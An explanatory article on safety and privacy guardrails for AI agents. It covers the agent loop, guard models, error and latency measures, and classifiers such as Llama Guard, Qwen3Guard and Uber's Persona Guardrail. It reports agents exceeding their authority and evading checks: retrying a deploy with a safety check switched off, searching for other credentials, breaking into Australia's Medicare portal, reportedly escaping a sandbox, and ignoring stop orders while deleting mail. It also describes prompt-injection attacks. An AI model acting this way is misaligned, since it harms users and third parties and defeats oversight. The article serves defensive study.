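# Safety and privacy guardrails for AI agents: why they are needed, where they sit and how much delay they add

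## Agents, guardrails and the path of a request

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions until a task is done. It may search a mailbox, fill in a web form or run a command. A guardrail is a check outside the model. It inspects the model's inputs, attempted actions or outputs, and can allow them, block them, change them or refer the decision to a person. Companies add guardrails to catch harmful requests, leaks of personal data and actions the user never asked for. Each check adds delay and sometimes blocks harmless work.

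### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, describes agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The guide distinguishes them from workflows because an agent's model picks the next step, while in a workflow a programmer sets the order of steps beforehand. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly excludes simple chatbots, because their models do not control how the work proceeds.

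*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. An ordinary program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the main model, the language model that does the user's task. The main model's output, produced in tokens (words or pieces of words), is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as which email to open. The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the main model again. The loop ends when the main model replies to the user without calling another tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message.

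The main model only outputs text. Nothing happens in the outside world until the harness acts on that text, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, so a guardrail can stop an action before the harness carries it out.

The prompt also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, until the harness has to condense the conversation to save space. What the agent reads early on therefore normally stays in the main model's input through the final message.

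### A worked example

For example, a personal assistant might have access to its user's mail, calendar and web forms. The user types, "Book the physiotherapy my doctor's email recommends and tell my manager I'll be out Thursday." The assistant makes four tool calls and then replies.

| Step | What the main model outputs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool call to read the doctor's email | The text of the email, with the recommendation and the diagnosis behind it |
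| 2 | A tool call to search for clinics | A list of clinics with free appointments on Thursday |
| 3 | A tool call to submit one clinic's booking form | A confirmation with the time and address |
| 4 | A tool call to message the manager | A confirmation that the message went out |
| 5 | The reply to the user | Nothing: the loop ends |

The main model ran five times to handle the user's one-sentence request. Steps 1 and 2 gather information. Steps 3 and 4 change something outside the assistant, and either change may be awkward to undo. The instruction also leaves open which clinic to choose, what to enter in the form's optional fields and how much to tell the manager. The main model makes these choices with the diagnosis in its prompt from step 1 onward.

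*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact notation for the same process. The user's request is u, the tool specifications are T, the action at step t is aₜ and the observation that follows it (the tool result) is oₜ. The history before step 3 is H₃ = {(a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂)}, and the full record of the task, from the request to the last observation, is the trajectory. A guard model, which is a guardrail that is itself a trained model, can audit a finished trajectory, but that is too late to prevent a bad booking. It can also take u, T, H₃ and the proposed a₃ and give a verdict before the harness submits the booking form, when the booking can still be stopped.

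### What a guardrail does

The simplest guardrails return one of two verdicts. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. A guard model reads each incoming request and each outgoing response, compares it with a written list of what that agent is for, and outputs a single token, allow or block. It does not check the tool calls in between, so in the physiotherapy task it would read only the user's sentence and the reply at step 5.

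Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail that checks an agent's intermediate steps. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of those requests, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a guard model decides whether to approve actions instead. When it blocks one, the harness returns the refusal to the main model as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and the task continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. A second check scans tool results for prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in material the agent reads. It adds a warning to suspicious text before the main model receives it, but doesn't block the text.

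*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises the two-way verdict, which it finds in a range of agent guardrails. A binary guard can only send doubtful cases to the user, so it doesn't clearly separate asking from refusing. The paper proposes three verdicts instead: execute, ask or refuse. In step 3, if the doctor's email names no clinic, the sensible verdict on a booking at an expensive one is probably "ask".

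A guardrail does not have to be a model. OpenAI's guide lists blocklists, limits on input length and pattern-matching rules alongside safety classifiers and filters for personal data. It also suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool only reads data, whether its effects can be reversed and how much money is at stake. Under this suggestion, the agent would pause for a check before using a high-risk tool.

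### Guardrails, training, permissions and sandboxes

Developers have other ways to keep an agent safe, and people often use the word "guardrail" for all of them. They are easiest to tell apart by how each would handle the same fault. Suppose that at step 4 the main model drafts a message to the manager that includes the diagnosis as well as the absence.

Safety training changes the main model itself to make it less likely to write such a message, but it cannot guarantee that the model never will. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents its guardrail as a complement to training, an external verifier that catches mistakes the trained model still makes and doesn't require retraining the agent. *Building effective agents* reports that using one model instance for the task and another for screening tends to work better than using a single call for both. The auto mode team extended this separation by removing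 the main model's prose from the guard model's input, because persuasive excuses in that prose could lead the guard model to a wrong decision.

Access permissions set in advance which tools and data the agent may use. This assistant has permission to send mail, and its user told it to write to the manager, so its permissions allow the message. A permission can be narrower, such as read-only access to the mailbox, but it typically applies to a kind of action, regardless of whether this paragraph belongs in this email.

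A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes one in which commands can by default write only inside the working folder and contact only approved domains. The network filter checks the destination's name but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so the diagnosis can still leave the sandbox if the mail server is an approved destination. Sandboxes are most useful when the other defences fail, because they limit the damage. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls the auto mode classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and recommends adding isolation when the agent runs unattended.

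Of the four, only the guardrail reads this message and judges it. It could still judge wrongly, and it can judge only what passes the point where the developer placed it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure the second limit in *guardscope*.

Real products combine these mechanisms. In auto mode, fixed permission rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, and the guard model checks only the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Some access-control systems also apply rules to the details of each tool call, so they work as guardrails even though they aren't called that. OpenAI's guide advises developers to combine guardrails with authentication, strict access controls and ordinary software security.

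### Measuring errors and delay

A guardrail can block too much or too little. At step 3 it might stop the booking because the form contains a date of birth, even though the clinic needs it. At step 4 it might let the diagnosis through. The table defines these errors and the other common measures and illustrates them with invented numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False block | The guardrail stops a harmless item. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it stops. | It stops 4 of 1,000 harmless tool calls: 0.4%. |
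| Miss | The guardrail lets a harmful item through. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. | It passes 8 of 50 harmful tool calls: 16%. |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 30 of 200 attempts succeed: 15%. |
| Utility | The share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the guardrail in place | The agent completes 85 of 100 tasks: 85%. |
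| Latency | The delay between a request and its result | A check receives the booking form and returns a verdict 40 milliseconds (ms) later: 40 ms. |
| Median | The middle value, or typical case | Ten checks take 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 22, 25, 30, 58 and 400 ms: the median is 21 ms. |
| P90 | The value that 90% of cases stay within | Nine of those ten checks take 58 ms or less: P90 is 58 ms. |

The two error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%. If an agent made 10,000 harmless calls and 50 harmful ones, a classifier with those error rates would block about 40 of the harmless calls and about 41 of the harmful ones, so roughly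 half of its blocks would be mistakes despite the low false-positive rate. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Developers can usually lower one error rate by accepting a rise in the other. When Anthropic scored the first, stricter stage of the same classifier alone, it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Other teams use different names for these rates. Pal and colleagues report a "false-approved rate" (the miss rate) of 4.7% and a "false-blocked rate" of 3.6% for their best configuration on a benchmark they built.

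Attack success rate and utility measure the whole agent, including its guardrail. A planted instruction that gets past the guardrail may still fail because the main model doesn't follow it, so the attack success rate can be lower than the guardrail's miss rate. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for prompt injection, measures two kinds of utility. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.

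Papers often report results as relative changes, which need careful reading. Zheng and colleagues report that their guard model cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% relative to an unguarded agent, on AgentDojo and a related test, while average utility fell by 2.8 percentage points. If attacks had succeeded 20% of the time without the guard, that cut would lower the success rate to about 4.5%.

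Quoting both the median and P90 for delay shows how long slow cases take as well as typical ones. The ten invented checks in the table average 63 ms, which describes none of them well. In Uber's serving tests, at loads between 5 and 50 requests per second, the guard model's median latency was 19 to 25 ms and its P90 was 57 to 61 ms. At the highest load, the slowest 1% of calls took more than 104 ms. These figures cover the model call alone, without the network or the surrounding application. Latency figures are also hard to interpret without knowing the test set-up, since the same model had a median of 95 ms in the team's comparison of candidate models.

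### From moderating text to judging actions

Guardrails for language models began as chat moderation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a model to label a user's prompt or an assistant's reply as safe or unsafe under six categories, including violence, weapons and criminal planning. Until then, developers had borrowed tools built for moderating online posts, which did not distinguish a person's request from a system's response. Llama Guard made that distinction, but it still judged only text. *AgentTrust* gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard's label for the command depends on the surrounding text, but the command is dangerous because nobody can reverse it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that once a model acts, safety depends on whether the whole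 sequence of actions stays within explicit constraints. Newer guardrails check what an agent is about to do. Safiron (2025) assessed an agent's complete plan before it started, and by 2026 TS-Guard and StepGuard were assessing each tool call before it ran. Zheng and colleagues found that StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three sets of full agent trajectories, compared with 46.5% for a later version of Llama Guard. The chat moderator was still more accurate on TS-Bench-Harm, a set of single tool calls, scoring 82.2% to StepGuard's 73.8%.

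## Why access to data and tools raises the stakes

A user can ignore a chatbot's mistake because it arrives as text, but an agent's harness may have acted on a mistake before anyone reads it. The physiotherapy assistant needs all of its tools for the task, and each can do damage that a chatbot could not.

### What changes when a model acts

Some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. The user can probably cancel the booking from step 3, perhaps for a fee. But if the message at step 4 includes the diagnosis, the user can't undo the disclosure once the manager has read it.

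Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, had this kind of trouble in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a personal agent that manages mail and calendars. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, told it to confirm before acting, and then gave it access to the real inbox. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages in which Yue orders the agent to stop. They didn't work, and Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. Ahmed attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox and to "compaction effects". Yue's instruction was only text in the main model's prompt, so it could weaken or disappear when the harness condensed the conversation. A confirmation step built into the harness would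 not have depended on the prompt.

The assistant also reads text that its user did not write. The doctor wrote the email in step 1, the clinics wrote the listings in step 2, and anyone who knows the user's address can send them an email. The harness puts all of this into the same prompt as the user's request. The main model can't ignore every instruction from other people, because the user asked the assistant to follow the doctor's recommendation. Suppose a clinic wrote in its listing that booking assistants must include the patient's full medical history. That would be a prompt injection, and the main model would have to distinguish it from the doctor's advice even though both appear as text in the same prompt.

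By step 3 the assistant holds private data and has several ways to send it out. It needs both to leak the diagnosis, so an assistant that could read the doctor's email but only talk to its user could not leak it, and neither could one that could submit forms but had seen nothing private. Even the search in step 2 sends data out, because a query that names the condition passes it to whoever runs the search service. These leaks can happen without an attacker. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, some of them showing customer records.

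Finally, the harm can happen in the middle of a task without showing in the reply. At step 5 the assistant might write, "You're booked for 10 on Thursday, and I've told your manager you'll be out." That reply could be true and harmless even if the message to the manager disclosed the diagnosis. A guardrail that reads only the request and the reply, like the one at Uber, would have no reason to block either, and the user might not learn of the disclosure until the manager mentions it.

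### Four causes of dangerous actions

In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The table pairs each reason with a made-up example from the physiotherapy task.

| Cause | What goes wrong | In the physiotherapy task |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. | The booking form asks for an insurance number. The assistant searches years of old mail, finds one and enters it without asking. |
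| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect. | Two contacts share the manager's name, and the assistant writes to the wrong one. |
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent. | A clinic's listing tells assistants to send the patient's medical history, and the assistant does. |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own. | The assistant steers the booking towards one clinic for reasons unrelated to the request. |

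Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior and has published adapted versions of several cases. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of development in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third tried to deploy software, failed a safety check and retried with the check switched off. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

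Anthropic blames overeagerness for the token upload and says this kind of behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving taken a little too far. Overeagerness can also be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs running on a cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The agent was overeager in acting on a guess, and it may also have made a mistake, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

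None of these published cases involves an attacker or a model with its own agenda. Anthropic said at the time that it was not seeing such models in practice, though it tests every new model for this. It tuned its guard model mainly to the first two causes because it had real examples of them. A check on actions can block the deletion without determining whether the agent was careless, hijacked or too keen to finish.

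### Documented incidents

The best-documented case of an agent exceeding its task on someone else's system comes from Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without an account. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file.

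OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare breach had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but the agent did force its way into a health agency's server to answer an ordinary research question. This looks most like what Anthropic calls overeagerness, since the agent was after the kind of data its task called for. OpenAI used a different label. According to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the company said it discovered the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity".

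That discovery took almost two months. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified the Australian agency on 10 September, through an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the email went unnoticed until the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised. The government now plans an AI safety regulator and, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), rules that would make companies report such incidents quickly. Prompt reporting depends on someone noticing the incident, and a review months later cannot stop an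 action. The agent also ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how well those safeguards work.

In a later incident, customer records did leave a company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) summarises a security bulletin from WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers. A researcher told WorkOS that an agent built for security testing had escaped its sandbox during a benchmark and reached the company by accident. The claim of an escape rests on this account. WorkOS says that unauthorised access to one of its internal sales tools began on 25 October and that records were retrieved in bulk on 30 October, when the company noticed an unusual number of queries and cut off public access.

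Both of those agents were being tested, whereas the agent that set off a data exposure at Meta was an ordinary workplace assistant, and it did so without accessing the data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes an engineer who asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the flawed advice, and for more than two hours engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company data, including sensitive user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled". A guardrail that looks for dangerous commands could easily have allowed the agent's forum post, but a rule against posting without the user's consent would have blocked it.

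A workplace assistant can also read material that a company has told it not to. Companies can label emails as confidential to keep them away from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that searches and summarises a worker's messages and documents. In January 2026 Microsoft found that the assistant was still processing labelled emails in the sent and draft folders. Microsoft attributed this to a code error in an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. It fixed the bug and said in a statement published by DIGIT that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

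If so, no outsider read the emails, and "leak" is too strong a word. But a privacy safeguard had failed without any attack. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that the controls did not apply in two folders. Microsoft's defence also depends on employees' permissions having been right to begin with. Security experts who spoke to John (2026) for *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* worry about how much employees already have permission to see. A file that anyone could open but nobody knew about was fairly private in practice until an assistant could find it in response to a vague question.

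### Asking the user to approve each action

An alternative to an automated check is to ask the user before every action. In the physiotherapy task, this would mean four prompts and might work well. The user knows what they would rather keep from their manager, which a guard model can only infer, and would need to read only one form and one message carefully.

Coding agents ask for approval far more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. To measure how well people make them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous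 command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so having both check every command would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

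Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even early in a session testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

The size of this gap is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm, and developers protecting their own code might read more closely. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous. The user may well do better than the classifier at catching subtler problems, such as a message to a manager with one sentence too many. The announcement also doesn't give a false-block rate for this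 study, and a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these doubts are unlikely to explain the whole difference of 75 percentage points.

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Even so, people evidently do read and push back when the question is rare and in plain language, and prompts for single commands are neither.

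Many users let agents act without asking permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Without a guardrail, there is often no check on what these users' agents do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model did the grading and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

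Human judgment is still useful. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Approval probably works better when it is reserved for a few actions that matter. The physiotherapy assistant could search for clinics without asking, then show its user the completed form and the draft message before sending either. A guardrail would still have to decide which actions need approval.

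### Whether better training would be enough

If developers could train models to behave well, checks outside the model would add delay and false blocks for little gain. This argument against outside checks has become much stronger for prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, attacks on its newest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no additional safeguards.

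Even an agent that resists a stranger's instructions can exceed what its own user authorised. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, none involving an attacker. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Similarly, if the clinic's form rejected the booking, the physiotherapy assistant might email the clinic the doctor's entire letter instead, even though it had read nothing malicious.

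Further training may well reduce overeagerness too. But what an agent is authorised to do depends on the particular user, who often hasn't said, as with how much to tell the manager. A guard model lacks the same information, so it can also make mistakes, but it only has to judge whether the user authorised the action, while the main model also has to finish the task.

Better models also get longer assignments. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and a model that takes more actions has more chances to overstep, even if each action is safer than before. Pressure to finish may add to the risk. OpenAI investigated agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and found that they behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible (Fortune, 2026).

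It is harder to say how often a guardrail is still needed with a well-trained model. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But most of those blocks could be false positives. At the 0.4% false-positive rate from Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 25 harmless calls would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false block.

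## Classifying harmful and out-of-scope text

A content guard model decides whether a piece of text is acceptable. These models differ mainly in where their rules come from. Llama Guard and similar models learn a fixed set of harm categories in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy each time it runs, and Uber's Persona Guardrail compares each message with a description of what a particular agent is for.

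### From text to verdict

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input to Llama Guard 4, a later version of the chat moderator that Inan and colleagues built. A program fills in a template that contains the task, a list of prohibited categories, the conversation and the required form of the answer. The task specifies whether to judge the user's message or the agent's reply. The 14 categories include violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and abuse of code interpreters. The program leaves out the reply when checking a user's message but includes both when checking a reply, because the request gives the reply context.

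Llama Guard is a language model, so its verdict is text. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as S7 for privacy. The surrounding program reads this output and determines what happens next.

A language model computes a probability for every possible token before it produces one. Inan and colleagues use the probability that the guard's first token is "unsafe" as its score. The program blocks the text when the score s is at least the developer's threshold τ.

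Suppose the user asks the physiotherapy assistant how many painkillers it would be dangerous to take at once, and the score is 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets the question through, while a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. The lower threshold catches more people who may be at risk, but it also blocks more patients who only want to take their medicine safely. Using only the model's written verdict is equivalent to setting a threshold of about 0.5, because the model normally writes the more likely of the two words.

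In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, according to Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones.

### Fixed categories

Llama Guard learned its categories from examples. For the first version, Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues also wanted the model to follow the list of categories in its input, so in some training examples they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". A developer can therefore drop a category or reword its description, and Meta's documentation explains how. However, a comparison table in *TRACE* (2026) marks every Llama Guard model as lacking support for custom categories.

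Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, has nine categories and was trained on about 1.19 million examples. Its main addition is a third label, "controversial", for text that some applications would allow and others would not. To find it, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter. When the two models' labels for an item differed, the team labelled it controversial. Developers can adjust the guard's strictness, much as they would by moving a threshold, by choosing strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

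The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives its results as F1 scores. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that are harmful and R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The scores here are multiplied by 100. A guard scores well only if both shares are high. On a set of prompts called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, the same model did better in loose mode, scoring 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode, because the people who labelled the two sets had used different standards for what counts as harmful.

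Headline comparisons of guard models are hard to trust. Across seven English prompt tests, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But the 90.0 uses whichever of its two modes did better on each test, and a developer could make that choice only after labelling some of their own traffic. Either mode alone averages about 86, which is still well ahead of both Llama Guards but slightly behind PolyGuard's 87.0.

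The categories also reflect what their makers care about. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers false information about governments and public figures. Llama Guard's nearest equivalent covers only false claims about elections. On the Qwen team's own Chinese test of political prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and Qwen3Guard 88.6. Llama Guard wasn't trained to enforce Qwen3Guard's political category, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it is a worse classifier.

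Both families are still standard baselines. *RePolicy* (2026) tests against Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, and *UniGuard* (October 2026) uses Qwen3Guard and the older Llama Guard 3.

### A policy read at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional safety classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take the policy and the text as separate inputs, so the developer can change the rules by editing the policy. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict.

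OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and a few short borderline examples. For the physiotherapy assistant, a policy on messages to employers might define health information, prohibit any mention of a condition or treatment, and permit dates of absence. Its examples might label "I'm out Thursday" as safe and "I'm out Thursday for my back" as a violation. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens per policy, although the model can handle about 10,000. It also warns that adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly but meaningfully.

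OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measures accuracy under several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if every label is right. The 120b model got 46.3% of cases right, the 20b model 43.6%, and OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. Accuracy on any single policy must be higher. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than the safeguard models. Its internal version of the tool is also slow and expensive enough that the company uses small classifiers to pick out the text worth sending to it.

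Real policies have exceptions, which make them much harder for guards to apply. A rule against mentioning health to an employer is simple to check on its own, but harder if a second rule allows the disclosure with the user's consent and a third requires a doctor's note for any absence longer than a week. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, then tested whether guards could identify exactly which rules each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when exceptions and conditions were added. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

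The guard's main difficulty seems to be combining rules. When the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it, the guard named the exact set of broken rules in 42.3% of the cases with exceptions and conditions. But those policies average about 29 rules, so this method needs about 29 calls to check one conversation, and somebody has to work out beforehand which rules affect which. The test is also stricter than most guardrails need, because a guard that found five of six broken rules would fail it but still block the conversation.

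A guard can also reach the right verdict without relying on the policy. In an experiment described in *LPG* (2026), researchers deleted from the policy only the rules that each unsafe text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to enforce user-written policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard might well keep enforcing a rule after a developer removes it from the policy.

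More recent work tries to keep this flexibility with less computation. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that determines which policies require written reasoning. Its overall F1 score is 90.3, against 90.5 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 (2026) also judges text against criteria supplied with it. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which it introduces in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

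### What one agent is for

Asking a bank's assistant to plan a holiday wouldn't violate an ordinary harm policy, but the bank may not want its assistant to do it, because the answer could be wrong and the bank would be responsible for it. Pal and colleagues designed Persona Guardrail to stop out-of-scope requests like this as well as attacks.

One approach divides the set Q of all possible queries to an agent into two non-overlapping sets, Q_allow and Q_block. Q_allow contains every query consistent with the agent's purpose. Q_block contains malicious and unsafe queries and, if the company wants, harmless ones that are out of scope. Nobody can list every query in either set, so the team describes the sets in words. A language model reads the agent's code, tools and instructions and drafts a list of allowed purposes. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and the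 team extends the list to cover legitimate requests that the draft missed.

The team considered four ways to compare a message with these descriptions. The fastest was to convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the closest stored examples of allowed and blocked requests. This handled unfamiliar requests poorly, and someone would have had to maintain examples for every agent. A classifier fine-tuned on each agent's examples did well on the agents it had seen, but worse on new agents or after a change in the rules. A hybrid that used embeddings for clear cases and sent the rest to a language model was accurate, but left two systems to maintain.

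Uber chose the fourth option, a language model that reads the description along with each message. One model can serve every agent this way, because only the description changes. The published comparison rates the four designs only as low, medium or high on each criterion, so it is hard to tell how close the decision was.

Uber also had to choose a language model. On one production agent, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the sample. Uber evidently considered it important not to turn away real customers, and it deployed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99% to 100%. But this model let through 15% of a generic set of attacks, twice the rate of a similar model that the team rejected as too slow.

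### Allowed lists and prohibited lists

To test the guardrail, Pal and colleagues built a set of 2,180 labelled user requests and agent replies for four imaginary assistants that handle office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Of these, 1,004 are harmless, 500 are attacks and 496 are out of scope. The remaining 180 combine a legitimate request with an illegitimate one, and the team scored them separately. The hardest out-of-scope messages are 288 requests that are normal for one assistant but sent to another, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant.

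The team ran the same model with different instructions. In the baseline, it acted as a generic judge with only a general description of the assistant. The other versions gave the model a list of allowed purposes, a list of prohibited ones, or both.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
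| First allowed list | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowed list | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Prohibited list only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowed list and prohibited list | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

All five versions caught most of the attacks. An attempt to export someone's mailbox or override the assistant's instructions looks suspicious whatever the assistant is for. The versions differed mostly on out-of-scope messages, of which the prohibited list caught about one in seven.

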